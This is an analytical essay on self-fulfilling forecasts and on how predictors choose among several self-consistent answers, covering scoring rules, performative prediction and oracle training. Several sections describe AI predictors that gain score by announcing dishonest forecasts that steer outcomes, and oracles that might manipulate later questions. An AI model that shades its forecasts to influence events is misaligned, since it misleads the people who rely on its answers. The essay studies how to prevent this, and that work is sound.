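# Whether Systematic Fixed-Point Selection Counts as Acting on and Wanting Outcomes

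## Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about the event it describes. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Social scientists have argued about such forecasts since at least the 1920s, mostly over whether anyone can correctly predict social events in public. A less familiar problem arises when several forecasts would each come true if announced. The forecaster, whether a person or a computer program, settles on one of them, and the result affects other people. It is unclear whether the forecaster has acted on the world or only described it, and whether it makes sense to say the forecaster wanted the result.

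Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks a predictor, a system whose only output is a forecast, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. If the predictor announces 0.1, people's reactions give the startup exactly a 10% chance of success. If it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 90%. Announcing 0.8 would also be accurate, but only precariously. All three answers are accurate when given, but the founder's prospects depend heavily on which one the predictor gives.

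Heitzig makes the story exact with a reaction function, a rule g that takes the announced forecast p and returns the true probability of success once people have read it:

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

A forecast with g(p) = p is still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is *self-consistent*, or in mathematical terms a fixed point of g. Here that happens when the long product equals zero, so at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. (The last factor is zero only at p = −1/3, which is not a probability. Its job is to keep the curve rising and to hold it between 0.05 and 0.95.) A few values show how the rest of the range behaves:

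| Forecast announced, p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability afterwards, g(p) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the true probability on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of true probabilities starts slightly above the diagonal and crosses it at 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.8 the curve is below the diagonal, by about 0.09 at the deepest, so forecasts in that range are too high. Between 0.8 and 0.9 it is above the diagonal by less than 0.005, and after 0.9 it drops below again.

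The steepness of the curve at each crossing explains the word "precariously". At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so moving the forecast one percentage point away from the crossing moves the true probability by only about half a point. At 0.9 the slope is 0.79. At 0.8 it is 1.17, so the true probability moves further than the forecast did.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted this curve to real investors. Some experimental evidence does suggest that forecasts can affect outcomes. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses as its main example the Oak School experiment of 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom intellectually. They had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the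 others. Later reviewers warned against overstating the size of the effect. The size matters here because weak reactions to a forecast cannot produce a case like the founder's.

### Public and private predictions

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, separated private predictions from public ones. A private prediction does not affect what it describes, because nobody whose behaviour matters learns of it. A public prediction may change what happens. In the startup story, Heitzig sets the chance of success at 0.4 if the predictor gives no answer, so a consultant who writes 0.4 on a slip of paper and locks it in a drawer is right. If she publishes 0.4, the chance falls to 0.31 and her forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.31 instead would also be wrong, because it would lower the chance to about 0.23.

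Whether a forecast affects its own outcome depends on whether anyone reads and believes it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter their own targets, attributes such effects to any prediction about people. That is too broad, since the slip in the drawer is also about people, but nobody reads it.

A problem like the consultant's led the economist Oskar Morgenstern to argue in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that made it wrong. In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public prediction of market prices exists under mild conditions. Herbert Simon proved the same in 1954 for election forecasts, where voters may move toward the predicted winner or the underdog. For a single probability,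 the proof is short enough to do by hand.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains this with a drawing of a square and its diagonal. A point on the left edge shows what happens if the forecast is 0, and a point on the right edge shows what happens if the forecast is 1. Any unbroken line that joins the two points and stays within the square must touch the diagonal, and forecast and outcome agree wherever it does.

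Let d(p) = g(p) − p, the gap between the true probability and the forecast. Since g(p) is always between 0 and 1, d(0) ≥ 0 and d(1) ≤ 0. If a continuous function is at or above zero at p = 0 and at or below zero at p = 1, it must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. For the startup, d(0) = 0.05 and d(1) = −0.05.

This argument depends on continuity. Suppose the investors rescue any company with a forecast below 0.5, which gives it a 0.8 chance, and neglect all the others, which leaves them with a 0.2 chance. The curve then jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast is self-consistent.

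Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the 1954 argument assumes a forecaster who knows the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If investors only half believe the predictor, the reaction curve changes and crosses the diagonal at a different point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

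More recently, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a learning procedure can efficiently find valid public forecasts from observed results, without knowing the reaction function in advance or assuming that it is continuous. This result uses a weaker standard of correctness, under which the forecaster may randomise and its forecasts must agree with outcomes on average across a chosen set of statistical tests. In the rescue example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.50, about half of the companies will succeed. That nearly matches its average forecast, although either number taken alone is badly wrong.

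### Several correct answers

There can be more than one self-consistent forecast, because the curve must meet the diagonal at least once but can cross it again. A curve that starts above the diagonal, ends below it, and passes through it wherever they meet crosses an odd number of times. If there are three crossings, the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it at the middle one, which is why the startup has an unstable value between two more stable ones.

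Several forecasts can be self-consistent only if people react strongly enough that raising the forecast by one point somewhere raises the chance of success by more than one point. If the slope of g stays below 1 everywhere, the gap d(p) falls steadily as p rises and can reach zero only once. In Heitzig's curve the slope climbs to about 1.3 near p = 0.65, so raising the forecast by ten points there raises the chance of success by about thirteen.

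Palacio-Vera's model, which has two kinds of people, may explain where reactions that strong come from. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think everyone else will take, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. A population of trackers makes expectations self-fulfilling. Investors who fund a company because they think others will fund it are trackers, so the founder's case is at least not far-fetched.

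Economists disagree about how often such situations have several possible outcomes. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, argue that the multiplicity often depends on the unrealistic assumption that people know for certain what others will do. If each person has only a noisy signal, their models of bank runs and similar events yield a single outcome, determined by the underlying conditions. This is a reason to be less confident that every self-fulfilling story has three crossings. But Morris and Shin also find that public information has a disproportionately large influence on the outcome compared with private information. A forecast that every investor reads is public information, so it may still have a large influence even when only one outcome is possible.

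When several self-consistent forecasts exist, no one can tell from the results that the predictor settled on one of them. Probability forecasts are correct if they are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the companies given a forecast of 0.1 succeed. Suppose a hundred founders are in the same position, and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be self-consistent. If all the founders hear 0.1, about ten companies succeed, and an auditor would conclude that the forecaster was excellent and the year was bad for startups. If they all hear 0.9, about ninety succeed, and the auditor would rate the forecaster just as highly and conclude that startups were booming. King and Mertens's main complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies is that a forecast that comes true produces no error signal, so nothing prompts people or machines to look again. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion mathematically,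 that data gathered under such a forecaster can look just as if the forecaster had no influence.

### What makes a selection systematic

A predictor that settles on 0.1 for one founder may have done so by accident. The selection is *systematic* if it would recur in similar cases, with other founders and somewhat different curves. That is a claim about a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass that would shatter if struck. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and in the same way a predictor that has answered only one question can already have a systematic leaning. (The match between dispositions and "would" statements is imperfect. A fragile glass in good packing would survive the blow.)

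Some systematic selections also *track* a feature of the outcome, meaning that if the feature moved to a different self-consistent forecast, the selection would move with it. One such feature could be certainty. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. A predictor that tracked certainty would therefore not select 0.8, but certainty alone would not decide between 0.1, where the startup will probably fail, and 0.9, where it will probably thrive. Given the slopes above, a predictor that tracked stability would select 0.1, while one that tracked what is good for the founder would select 0.9.

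A single answer of 0.1 is poor evidence of what a predictor tracks, because it fits a leaning towards small numbers as well as it fits a leaning towards stability. One way to tell these apart is to ask how likely the startup is to *fail*. If the new wording doesn't change how investors react, the self-consistent answers are now 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A predictor that leans towards small numbers announces 0.1 again, and this time the company flourishes. A predictor that tracks stability switches to 0.9, and the company struggles as before. Both predictors are systematic, but only the one that switches is tracking something about the startup.

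### Two questions

Heitzig says that several values satisfy the equation in the founder's case, and that "choosing among them is an act." Heitzig also worries that a capable system could use this discretion to favour outcomes it likes, for example by coming to prefer worlds that are easier to predict. These separate claims correspond to the two questions that the rest of the discussion has to answer: whether the selection is something the predictor *does*, and whether the predictor *wants* the result.

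Philosophers of action often start from Wittgenstein's puzzle about what is left over when one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The most widely held answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls the causal theory, is that a movement is an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Fire is active when it burns a log, but it does not act in this sense.

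The most widely held family of theories defines desire in terms of behaviour. In the simplest version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A more demanding version requires being disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring the outcome about.

Together, these standard answers risk being circular. If an output counts as an action only when a desire causes it, and a desire is only a disposition to act, then someone who doubts that the predictor acts can use that doubt to deny that it has desires, and vice versa. Any verdict on the predictor therefore needs an independent account of either what makes an output an action or what else a desire involves.

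The rival to Heitzig's view is that the outcome is a side effect of how the predictor works and breaks ties. The predictor had to give a number, more than one was correct, and some detail of its mechanism determined which one it gave. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of the outlook behind this rival view in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They hold that when an honest predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers, it produces "predictions about the world, not choices made to bring about a preferred outcome". Their claim covers only predictors whose training never rewards them for the consequences of their forecasts.

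Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing picking from choosing. People choose when their preferences determine which alternative they take, and they pick when they are indifferent, as shoppers often are in a grocery store. According to *The Concept of Picking*, a person who has no reason left to prefer one option must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. This supports the rival answer less than it may seem to, because a shopper who takes one of two identical tins has plainly acted, even though she did not want that tin more than the other. If the predictor is like her, it could count as acting on outcomes without wanting them.

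Regularity alone does not show that a predictor wants an outcome. A right-handed shopper may take the tin on the right every week without caring where the tins stand. If she kept choosing the same brand after the shop rearranged its shelves, that would suggest she cares about the brand. Which case a predictor resembles depends on whether it came to favour one self-consistent forecast through the score it receives, its training history, or a rule someone wrote beforehand.

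## Selection by score: a predictor that gains from influencing the outcome

Meteorologists, psychologists and economists grade probability forecasts with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Under the quadratic rule, the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a startup a 0.9 chance of success, the loss is 0.01 if the startup succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The score is the negative of the loss, so a lower loss means a higher score.

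If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared error of the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty of the event. The consultant who locks her forecast in a drawer cannot change q, which is 0.4 in her case, so the second term is 0.24 whatever she writes. Writing 0.4 keeps the total at 0.24, writing 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and writing 0 raises it to 0.40. A scoring rule is *proper* if, as here, an honest forecast always gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does equally well. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

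### When the forecast moves the event

Once investors read the forecast, the true chance is g(p), and the expected loss becomes (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)). Both terms now depend on the announcement, so a predictor can lower its loss either by being more accurate or by making the event less uncertain.

The derivative shows how these two incentives compare. Multiplying out the expected loss and reversing the sign gives the expected score, V(p) = −p² + 2p·g(p) − g(p). Its slope is

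V′(p) = −2p + 2g(p) + 2p·g′(p) − g′(p) = 2(g(p) − p) + g′(p)(2p − 1).

The first part, 2(g(p) − p), is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so it rewards moving the forecast toward the true chance. The second part, g′(p)(2p − 1), is the *influence term*. Here g′(p) is the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast, and 2p − 1 is the predictor's stake in the event, which is its score if the startup succeeds minus its score if the startup fails. A predictor that announces 0.9 scores 0.8 more if the startup succeeds, one that announces 0.1 scores 0.8 more if it fails, and one that announces 0.5 scores the same either way.

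At a self-consistent forecast, the first part is zero. The influence term is also zero only if the forecast is exactly 0.5 or the reaction curve is flat there. At any other self-consistent forecast, a perfectly accurate predictor can improve its score by becoming slightly inaccurate. For example, if it moves from 0.9 to 0.91, the true chance rises to about 0.908. The new error worsens the score by about 0.000005, while the fall in uncertainty improves it by about 0.006.

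On Heitzig's curve for the startup, the numbers come out as follows:

| Forecast announced | True probability afterwards | Matching part | Influence term | Slope of expected score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.53 | −0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.09 |
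| 1 | 0.95 | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.06 | 0.05 |

The loss is highest, at about 0.25, for a forecast near 0.56, and it decreases steadily as the forecast moves from there to 0 or 1. A score-maximising predictor, which compares expected scores and counts the effects of its own forecast, therefore announces either 0 or 1. Neither forecast is self-consistent, because the startup has a 5% chance of succeeding after a forecast of 0 and a 95% chance after a forecast of 1. The predictor "prefers" these forecasts to the three accurate ones only in the sense that they score better.

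An auditor can detect this, unlike the choice between two accurate forecasts, because about five in every hundred companies with a forecast of 0 will have succeeded.

Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected loss, although the first nearly guarantees the founder's failure and the second her success, so something other than the score has to break the tie. The expected loss is g(0) for a forecast of 0 and 1 − g(1) for a forecast of 1, and these are equal only because Heitzig's curve runs from exactly 0.05 to exactly 0.95. If enthusiastic investors could raise the chance of success to 0.96, the predictor would forecast 1.

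Changing the scoring rule also breaks the tie. The logarithmic rule's penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit, so a predictor that maximises its expected score never announces 0 or 1 here. Its two best candidates are about 0.02 (expected loss 0.255) and about 0.975 (expected loss 0.232), so it announces 0.975, and the startup probably thrives. The consultant with the drawer would write 0.4 under either rule.

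A third way to break the tie is to add a bonus to the quadratic score whenever the startup succeeds. The rule remains strictly proper, because a forecaster without influence cannot affect the bonus. A predictor with influence would announce 1 if the bonus were positive, however small, and 0 if it were negative. So a rule can pass the usual test for honesty and still reward the predictor for one particular outcome.

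### Why accurate forecasts lose

A general analysis of this problem comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, who proved that it affects every strictly proper rule. Their proofs use the expected score of an honest forecast, written here as H(p), for an event whose chance is p. For the quadratic rule H(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5 and rises towards both ends. For any strictly proper rule H is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, though the bottom of the bowl need not be in the middle. The slope of the expected score then has the same two parts as before:

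V′(p) = H″(p)(g(p) − p) + g′(p)H′(p).

Because of the bowl shape, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. For any yes-or-no event, the best self-consistent forecast is therefore either the lowest or the highest, depending on the scoring rule. The startup's 0.8 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so no strictly proper rule can make it the best of the three.

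Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the predictor had to choose among these under the quadratic rule, 0.1 and 0.9 would tie, as they do for the founder. If it could choose any forecast, the best choice on their reaction curve would be 1, with an expected loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best low forecast, which is near 0.03. The score-maximising predictor would therefore announce that a run is certain, and the bank would then have about a 95% chance of suffering one.

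The central result is that the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is 0 or 1. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope V′(p) must be zero there. If that forecast is also self-consistent, the matching part is zero, so the influence term must be zero too. That requires the crossing to fall exactly at the bottom of the bowl or where the reaction curve is flat. Such coincidences have probability zero when smooth reaction curves are drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour them.

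The problem arises even when only one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose that forecast is 0.6, and the chance of success moves 85% as far from 0.6 as the forecast does. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the true chance to 0.94 and has an expected loss of 0.06. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction curve where the chance moves less than the forecast and a dishonest forecast still scores better.

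A year earlier Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had calculated the size of the distortion in a simple case. The event has a chance p before anyone speaks, and the forecast pulls the chance a fraction α of the way towards itself. For α below one half, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the forecaster announces 0.8 and the true chance becomes 0.725.

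Chan also tried fining the forecaster for misreporting. If the expected fine is the square of the misreport, the forecast in this example falls from 0.8 to about 0.73. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.7, but no finite fine brings it to exactly 0.7, because the gain from influence is proportional to the size of the misreport and so exceeds the fine when the misreport is small enough. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying only on fines does make honesty optimal, but this requires an auditor who can tell how far the forecast was from the truth, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

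The influence term can push forecasts away from the extremes. Chan also considered elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and so makes the race closer. In these elections, the forecaster gains by reporting less confidence than it has, because a confident forecast would make the result harder to predict.

### What a better scoring rule can repair

At a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts of the slope cancel. Rearranging them gives the size of the error:

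p − g(p) = g′(p) · H′(p)/H″(p).

The error is the strength of the reaction multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. The ratio's absolute value is at most 0.5 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22 for the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic rule has less than half the worst-case error. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues get a much smaller error with an exponential rule, H′(p) = e^(Kp), which makes the ratio 1/K for every forecast. If the rule's designer knows a limit on how strongly people react, they can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

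The drawback of the exponential rule is that its stakes vary enormously with the forecast. The startup's reaction curve has a maximum slope of about 1.33, so keeping the error below one percentage point would require a K of about 133. The penalty for a small misreport would then be several billion times as large near a forecast of 2/3 as near a forecast of 1/2. A system trained on such a rule might learn almost nothing about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that guarantees such small errors, not just the exponential one, has stakes that vary exponentially.

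This repair does not remove the preference between fixed points. The exponential rule gives higher scores to high honest forecasts than to low ones, so the predictor would announce about 0.92 for the startup, close to the highest self-consistent forecast. A mirror-image rule would favour low forecasts. By choosing the rule, the designer would have made the predictor nearly honest but also, perhaps without noticing, decided whether the startup thrives.

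With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast for a yes-or-no event can only move along a line, but a forecast over three outcomes can move anywhere within a triangle. The proof constructs a reaction in which the predictor shifts its forecast in a direction where misreporting lowers its score very little, and people's response moves the true probabilities in a different direction, where its score rises steeply. When reactions are weak, the unavoidable error under any proper rule grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

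Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. For yes-or-no events, they made the event's probability change linearly with the forecast, using slopes from 0 to 1, and varied the position of the self-consistent forecast. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst errors reached the theoretical maximum, which at a slope of 0.5 is 25 percentage points for the quadratic rule and about 11 for the logarithmic rule. At steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, because almost any forecast is then close to the probability it produces.

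A second set of simulations used five outcomes, the quadratic rule and 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The distance between the announced and true probabilities averaged 0.100, roughly the effect of wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and was below 0.076 in half of the runs. The error correlated more closely with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31).

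The simulations use toy worlds, so their error sizes are weak evidence about real markets or elections. They also use straight-line reactions, which almost always have only one self-consistent forecast. They therefore measure how dishonest a score-maximising predictor becomes, but not how it would choose among several honest answers. The evidence on that choice is the convexity proof.

Machine learning researchers study the same effect under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* sorts most of the proposed algorithms into two groups. Some are designed to reach *stability*, a point where retraining changes nothing, which for a probability forecast means self-consistency. Others are designed to reach *optimality*,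 the lowest loss after accounting for the model's own influence. The second group is therefore designed to do what Oesterheld and colleagues regard as dishonest. That may be reasonable when the loss measures something people want less of, such as accidents, but it is a bad aim when people read the output to find out what is true.

More recent proposals for safe predictors mostly keep the scoring rule and change what the predictor can gain under it. Some train the predictor so that the term for its influence on the outcome drops out, and others score predictors against one another so that one's gain is another's loss. In Heitzig's proposal, an internal network estimates what would follow each hypothetical announcement, and a separate procedure chooses which answer to publish. As long as nothing about the published choice feeds back into the network's training, that training rewards only accuracy,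 and an ordinary proper scoring rule works as intended.

### Oracles whose training leaves the choice open

Developers could also end up with a score-maximising predictor without intending to build one. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) trained on historical records. Its answers during training cannot change past events, so the reaction curve is flat in every training example and the influence term is always zero.

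One program estimates the probability of each outcome and reports it. Another makes the same estimates, then searches for the report with the highest expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, they give the same answers to every historical question, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They may give different answers to the first public question whose answer depends on the oracle's report. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an event with self-consistent forecasts of 80% and 30%. The score maximiser chooses 80% because its expected quadratic loss is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for 30%. (If it may also give inaccurate answers, it might choose neither.) The truthful reporter has no preference between the two forecasts, so some other feature of the program determines which one it reports.

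They call an oracle *consequence-aware* if it considers the effects of its forecast when choosing it, and *consequence-blind* if it does not. They see some reason to expect truthful reporting, because searching for a higher score takes extra work that brings no reward during training. But they know of no way to guarantee truthful reporting or to test for it in advance.

The same records also leave open whether an oracle treats each forecast separately or cares about its total score over all the forecasts it will ever make. An oracle that minimised its total inaccuracy would do best if people stopped asking it questions, while one that maximised its total accuracy would benefit from an endless stream of easy questions. An oracle might also care about how accurate a forecast turns out in hindsight, which would give it a reason to use later answers to make an earlier one come true. Training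 it to consider only one forecast at a time would remove these incentives, but not the influence term, which arises within a single forecast.

One proposed remedy is to hide a small share of the oracle's answers until the events are over, and to train it only on those. The oracle then learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the founder, that prediction is 0.4, which becomes wrong once investors read it. Rubi and Johannes also point out that this remedy can fail when there are two oracles. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if people saw the other's answer but not its own. If the oracles influence each other this way, they can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, and there may again be several.

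Bengio and colleagues give a more recent reason for optimism. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce, because serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, and that training which never rewards consequences does not select for them. Their proof assumes this rarity, and the historical-records case gives some reason to doubt it. A score maximiser can produce coordinated errors by following one short rule, and its answers in training are as good as the truthful reporter's. The proof does not settle whether real training procedures produce such rules, which is an empirical question.

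### What the predictor has to represent

To choose a forecast by score, a predictor needs information about forecasts it does not make. Before it can announce 1 to the founder instead of 0.9, its internal state must reflect that 1 has an expected loss of 0.05 and 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. Heitzig notes that only the forecast actually made is ever compared with an outcome, so the predictor cannot get both figures for a single founder from observation alone. It must infer the rest from similar cases or from knowledge of how investors behave.

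It could do this in at least two ways. It could model the investors, work out the chance of success that would follow each possible announcement, and calculate the expected score from that. Or, as Oesterheld and colleagues observe, it could try forecasts at random, keep a running estimate of the score each one earns, and then announce the forecast with the highest estimate. Given enough similar founders, a system using this second method would reach the same extreme forecasts. It would need to store only a list of forecasts and their estimated scores, about −0.05 at either end and about −0.25 in the middle, with nothing that represents investors or even the startup's chance of success.

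Neither version has to represent the founder's success as good or bad. The quadratic rule gives the same number to a world where she has a 95% chance of success and one where she has a 5% chance. Neither version has to represent which forecasts are self-consistent either, because the comparison doesn't use that property.

Both versions do need to treat the announcement as something that can vary, and to account for how it changes the expected score by affecting the event. A consequence-blind predictor does not account for this effect. It may use detailed information about investors to estimate the startup's chances, but it holds that estimate fixed while it searches for the forecast that fits best. Its comparison of scores therefore leaves out any effect the forecast has on whether the founder succeeds.

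## Selection by training history: starting points, stability and simplicity

A consequence-blind predictor never compares the founder's possible futures, but it can end up at one self-consistent forecast rather than another. The simplest example is a retrained predictor, which its developers repeatedly refit to the outcomes that followed its last forecast. Suppose it starts at 0.4, the startup's chance of success when nobody hears a forecast, and announces this to a large group of founders in the same position. About 31% of them succeed. The developers refit the predictor to that result, so it announces 0.31 to the next group, and about 23% succeed. The next forecasts are 0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11. They approach 0.1, where forecasts and results agree, so refitting changes nothing.

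At each step, the predictor only adopts the last success rate as its new forecast. It has no estimate of what would have happened if it had forecast 0.9, and the procedure would not use one.

Other starting points give other endings:

| Starting forecast | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
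| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The starting points that lead to a given forecast make up its *basin of attraction*. On this curve, starting points below 0.8 lead to 0.1, and those above 0.8 lead to 0.9. A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast can determine whether later founders mostly fail or mostly thrive. If the developers picked the first forecast at random, it would lead to 0.1 four times out of five.

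The slopes of the reaction curve explain why no predictor ends up at 0.8. Close to a crossing, each round of refitting multiplies the distance from the crossing by roughly the slope there. At 0.1 the slope is 0.49, so the distance roughly halves every round, and at 0.9 it is 0.79, so the distance shrinks by about a fifth. At 0.8 it is 1.17, so the distance grows by about a sixth. A predictor that started at exactly 0.8 would stay there if every group of founders had exactly the expected success rate. But in a group of a hundred, the success rate is typically about four percentage points off the expected rate, and refitting then moves the forecast further away.

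Random variation also makes 0.9 less stable than 0.1. Between 0.8 and 0.9, refitting raises the forecast by less than half a percentage point per round, which is much less than the random variation in a group of a hundred. A few unlucky groups can take the forecast below 0.8, and from there it falls to 0.1. By a rough calculation, this usually happens within a few dozen rounds. A rise from 0.1 to above 0.8 is practically impossible. With ten thousand founders in each group, the variation is ten times smaller, and a predictor that reached 0.9 would stay near it.

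With small groups, where the retrained predictor settles depends on stability. It leaves 0.8 at once and 0.9 before long, but stays at 0.1, the most stable of the three. It stores only a single number, and nothing in it represents slopes, basins or stability. With large groups the starting point matters more, so the wording of the question can matter too. A predictor that starts at 0.15 when asked about success goes to 0.1, and the startup struggles, but one that starts at 0.15 when asked about *failure* is giving the startup a 0.85 chance of success, and the startup thrives.

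### What the training signal leaves out

If refitting converges, it leads to performative stability, not optimality. For the startup, an optimal forecast would be 0 or 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even if a different model would have a lower loss on the data its own use would produce.

The word "stable" can mislead here. Treutlein and Hudson proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, every self-consistent forecast is stable, including 0.8. Refitting to typical results would keep a predictor at 0.8 if it started there, but would never move it there from another forecast.

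Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss *learning* (fitting current conditions better) and *steering* (changing the conditions). Suppose a predictor announces 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.09. If it switched to 1 while the startup's chance stayed at 0.9, its loss would rise to 0.10, so learning alone would keep it at 0.9. But switching would also raise the chance to 0.95, reducing the loss to 0.05. A score-maximising predictor switches because it takes both effects into account, while a retrained predictor responds only to the first effect and stays at 0.9.

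Many machine-learning systems take small steps along the gradient, the slope of the score, rather than refitting completely each round. Let y be 1 if a startup succeeded and 0 if it failed. The quadratic score is −(p − y)², and its slope with respect to the forecast p is 2(y − p) with y held fixed. Averaged over many startups, this slope is 2(g(p) − p), the matching part of the slope of the expected score. The influence term is missing because the developers' records include whether each startup succeeded but not how its chances would have changed with a different forecast.

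Programmers can produce the same effect on purpose with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to use a quantity's value but treat it as constant when calculating slopes. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes does this automatically.

The stop-gradient can have a large effect. At a forecast of 0.6, the matching part of the slope is −0.12 and the influence term is +0.26. A predictor that followed the full slope from there would rise to 1, giving the startup a 95% chance of success. With the stop-gradient, a predictor with the same scoring rule, investors and first forecast would fall to 0.1.

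Treutlein and Hudson showed that other strictly proper rules only multiply the gap g(p) − p by a factor that is never negative, so where that factor is above zero they change the speed of the movement but not its direction. Step size can matter more, because complete refitting reaches a nearby self-consistent forecast only if the slope of the reaction curve there is between −1 and 1, while small gradient steps need only a slope below 1. Suppose each point added to a forecast lowers the true chance by 1.5 points, and 0.5 is self-consistent. Complete refitting from 0.6 gives 0.35, then about 0.73, then 0.16, and the swings keep widening. A predictor that moves only a quarter of the way each time goes from 0.6 to 0.54 to 0.51 and settles. The forecasts a predictor can settle on therefore depend on how its developers train it as well as on how people react.

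The idea of applying stop-gradients to predictors owes much to Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency*, which also considers whether training would lead a predictor to use one answer to influence later questions. A neural network might be able to answer one question slightly worse and thereby make a later question much easier. Training would weaken the parts of the network responsible for the worse answer. The gain on the later question would strengthen whatever parts produced the good answer, which need not be the parts that gave the worse one. Demski, who describes these intuitions as very rough, concludes that training tends not to reinforce such manipulation, so it adjusts beliefs to fit the world rather than changing the world to fit beliefs.

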